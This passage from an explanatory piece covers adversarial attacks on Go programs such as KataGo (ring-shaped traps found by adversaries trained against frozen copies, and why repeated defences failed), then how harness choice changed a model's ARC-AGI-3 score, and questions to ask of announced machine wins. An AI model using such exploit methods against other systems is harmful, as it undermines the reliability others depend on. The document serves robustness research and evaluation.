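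Pelrine's record shows that "superhuman" is ambiguous. KataGo would beat any professional who played normally, but it couldn't reliably beat Pelrine, an amateur who knew its weakness. That doesn't make him a better Go player than KataGo in the ordinary sense.

Ordinary play had not revealed the weakness. Go players, including professionals, had practised with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before. A few games against Fan Hui or Lee Sedol were very unlikely to expose such an obscure weakness in AlphaGo, if it had one. Outsiders can't try the attack on AlphaGo because it is private, but Timbers and colleagues trained a similar adversary against a private replica of AlphaZero, and it won 65% of games when the replica used 800 visits a move. AlphaGo's close relatives were therefore vulnerable to attacks of this general kind.

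The adversary practised on a frozen copy of the program, an unfair advantage that no human champion's opponent has, and this is a good reason not to count these games as a match. The games still matter to anyone who wants to rely on the program, because Pelrine needed only the records of some games and a program that would make the same mistake again, whereas a professional who had lost a ring of stones once would watch for it in the next game.

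### Attempts to repair KataGo

A beginner can learn to avoid the trap, but training KataGo against it gave only partial protection. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original adversary with only 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, using a slightly different ring.

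Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), including several of the same researchers, reported the most thorough test of defences so far in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They tested newer versions of KataGo with more of this special training, and ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the old type couldn't follow a ring all the way round.

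| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Special practice positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Special practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Attackers beat all of the defences, although the defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits won only 4% when the defender used 4,096. Even so, that attacker needed less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender.

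Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but a program that had learned to beat one often failed against another. The attack that won 91% instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating the board stopped it from taking a stone back.

The failure of the vision transformer suggests that the weakness doesn't come from the type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays opponents with its own blind spots isn't trained to correct them. They suggest training methods with a wider variety of opponents. DeepMind had done something like this for AlphaStar, using practice partners whose only purpose was to find flaws in the main program, but nobody has shown that it would make a Go program safe from new attacks. The researchers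 found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, so defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually be enough.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

Current tests of general models have a similar problem with conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based environments that resemble small video games and come without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal by experiment. ARC Prize, a foundation François Chollet co-founded, designed it partly to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, which he thought skill at a fixed game does not show. People can solve all of the environments.

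In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes each situation to the model and controls what it can remember, and it accounted for most of the difference. With the Standard harness, which produced the lower score, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its earlier hidden reasoning, and the software condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

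| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The better results were also cheaper, with the 99.9% run costing about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

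Many reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistaken comparison. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large improvement. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued that the official harness understated what Sol could do. If tripling applied to the 7.8% figure, Sol would have scored about 23% with those settings.

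Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the environments that way. The Provider Adapter comes closer to showing what a customer could get from the model, and arguably to matching the conditions for people, who remember their earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the 99.9% score and says the model has reached the test's ceiling, which is true only with the more helpful Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two kinds of score.

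ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here, so this is better evidence of efficient learning than a win after millions of practice games. However, the comparison counts only experience within the test, not what the model had learned beforehand.

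ARC Prize considers the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is a general AI, because the environments have fixed rules and definite goals. A fixed set of environments also can't adapt to the model the way Wang's adversary did. To look for hidden weaknesses, researchers would have to keep designing new environments around whatever was difficult for Astra, while checking that people could still solve them.

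### Questions to ask of an announced win

Canaan and colleagues list seven ways in which a contest between a person and a machine can be unfair, including differences in what each side can see, how fast it can act and how much it has practised. They conclude that a completely fair contest would require a machine that was essentially a flesh-and-blood human. If so, it is more useful to ask what the conditions of a match were and what conclusions they support than to ask whether the match was fair.

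- **Which opponent?** A title or world ranking is only a start. It also matters whether the opponent was playing their usual game, which TLO was not, and whether they had a serious reason to win.
- **Which rules?** These include time limits, maps, what the program could see and what software surrounded it. If two results come from different rules, the difference between them may not be progress.
- **How many games?** The count should include informal games and any that the developers left out of the headline. Even a long unbeaten run can miss a rare weakness. If one opponent in fifty can find it, a program has an 82% chance of getting through ten different opponents without meeting one who does.
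- **What hardware?** The computing needed to play and the computing needed to train are separate costs. AlphaStar played on a single desktop graphics processor, but DeepMind had trained each version on 16 of Google's TPU chips for up to 14 days. A program that needs an hour per move may be no use to anyone who has to act in a minute.
- **Could opponents study the program?** Kasparov complained that he had not seen Deep Blue's earlier games before the 1997 match, while IBM had prepared openings especially for him. Those openings never came up, so the preparation probably didn't decide the match, but Kasparov still had to learn about his opponent during play. The most informative test would let strong players examine the program's games for some months, play practice games against the same version, and only then begin the match.
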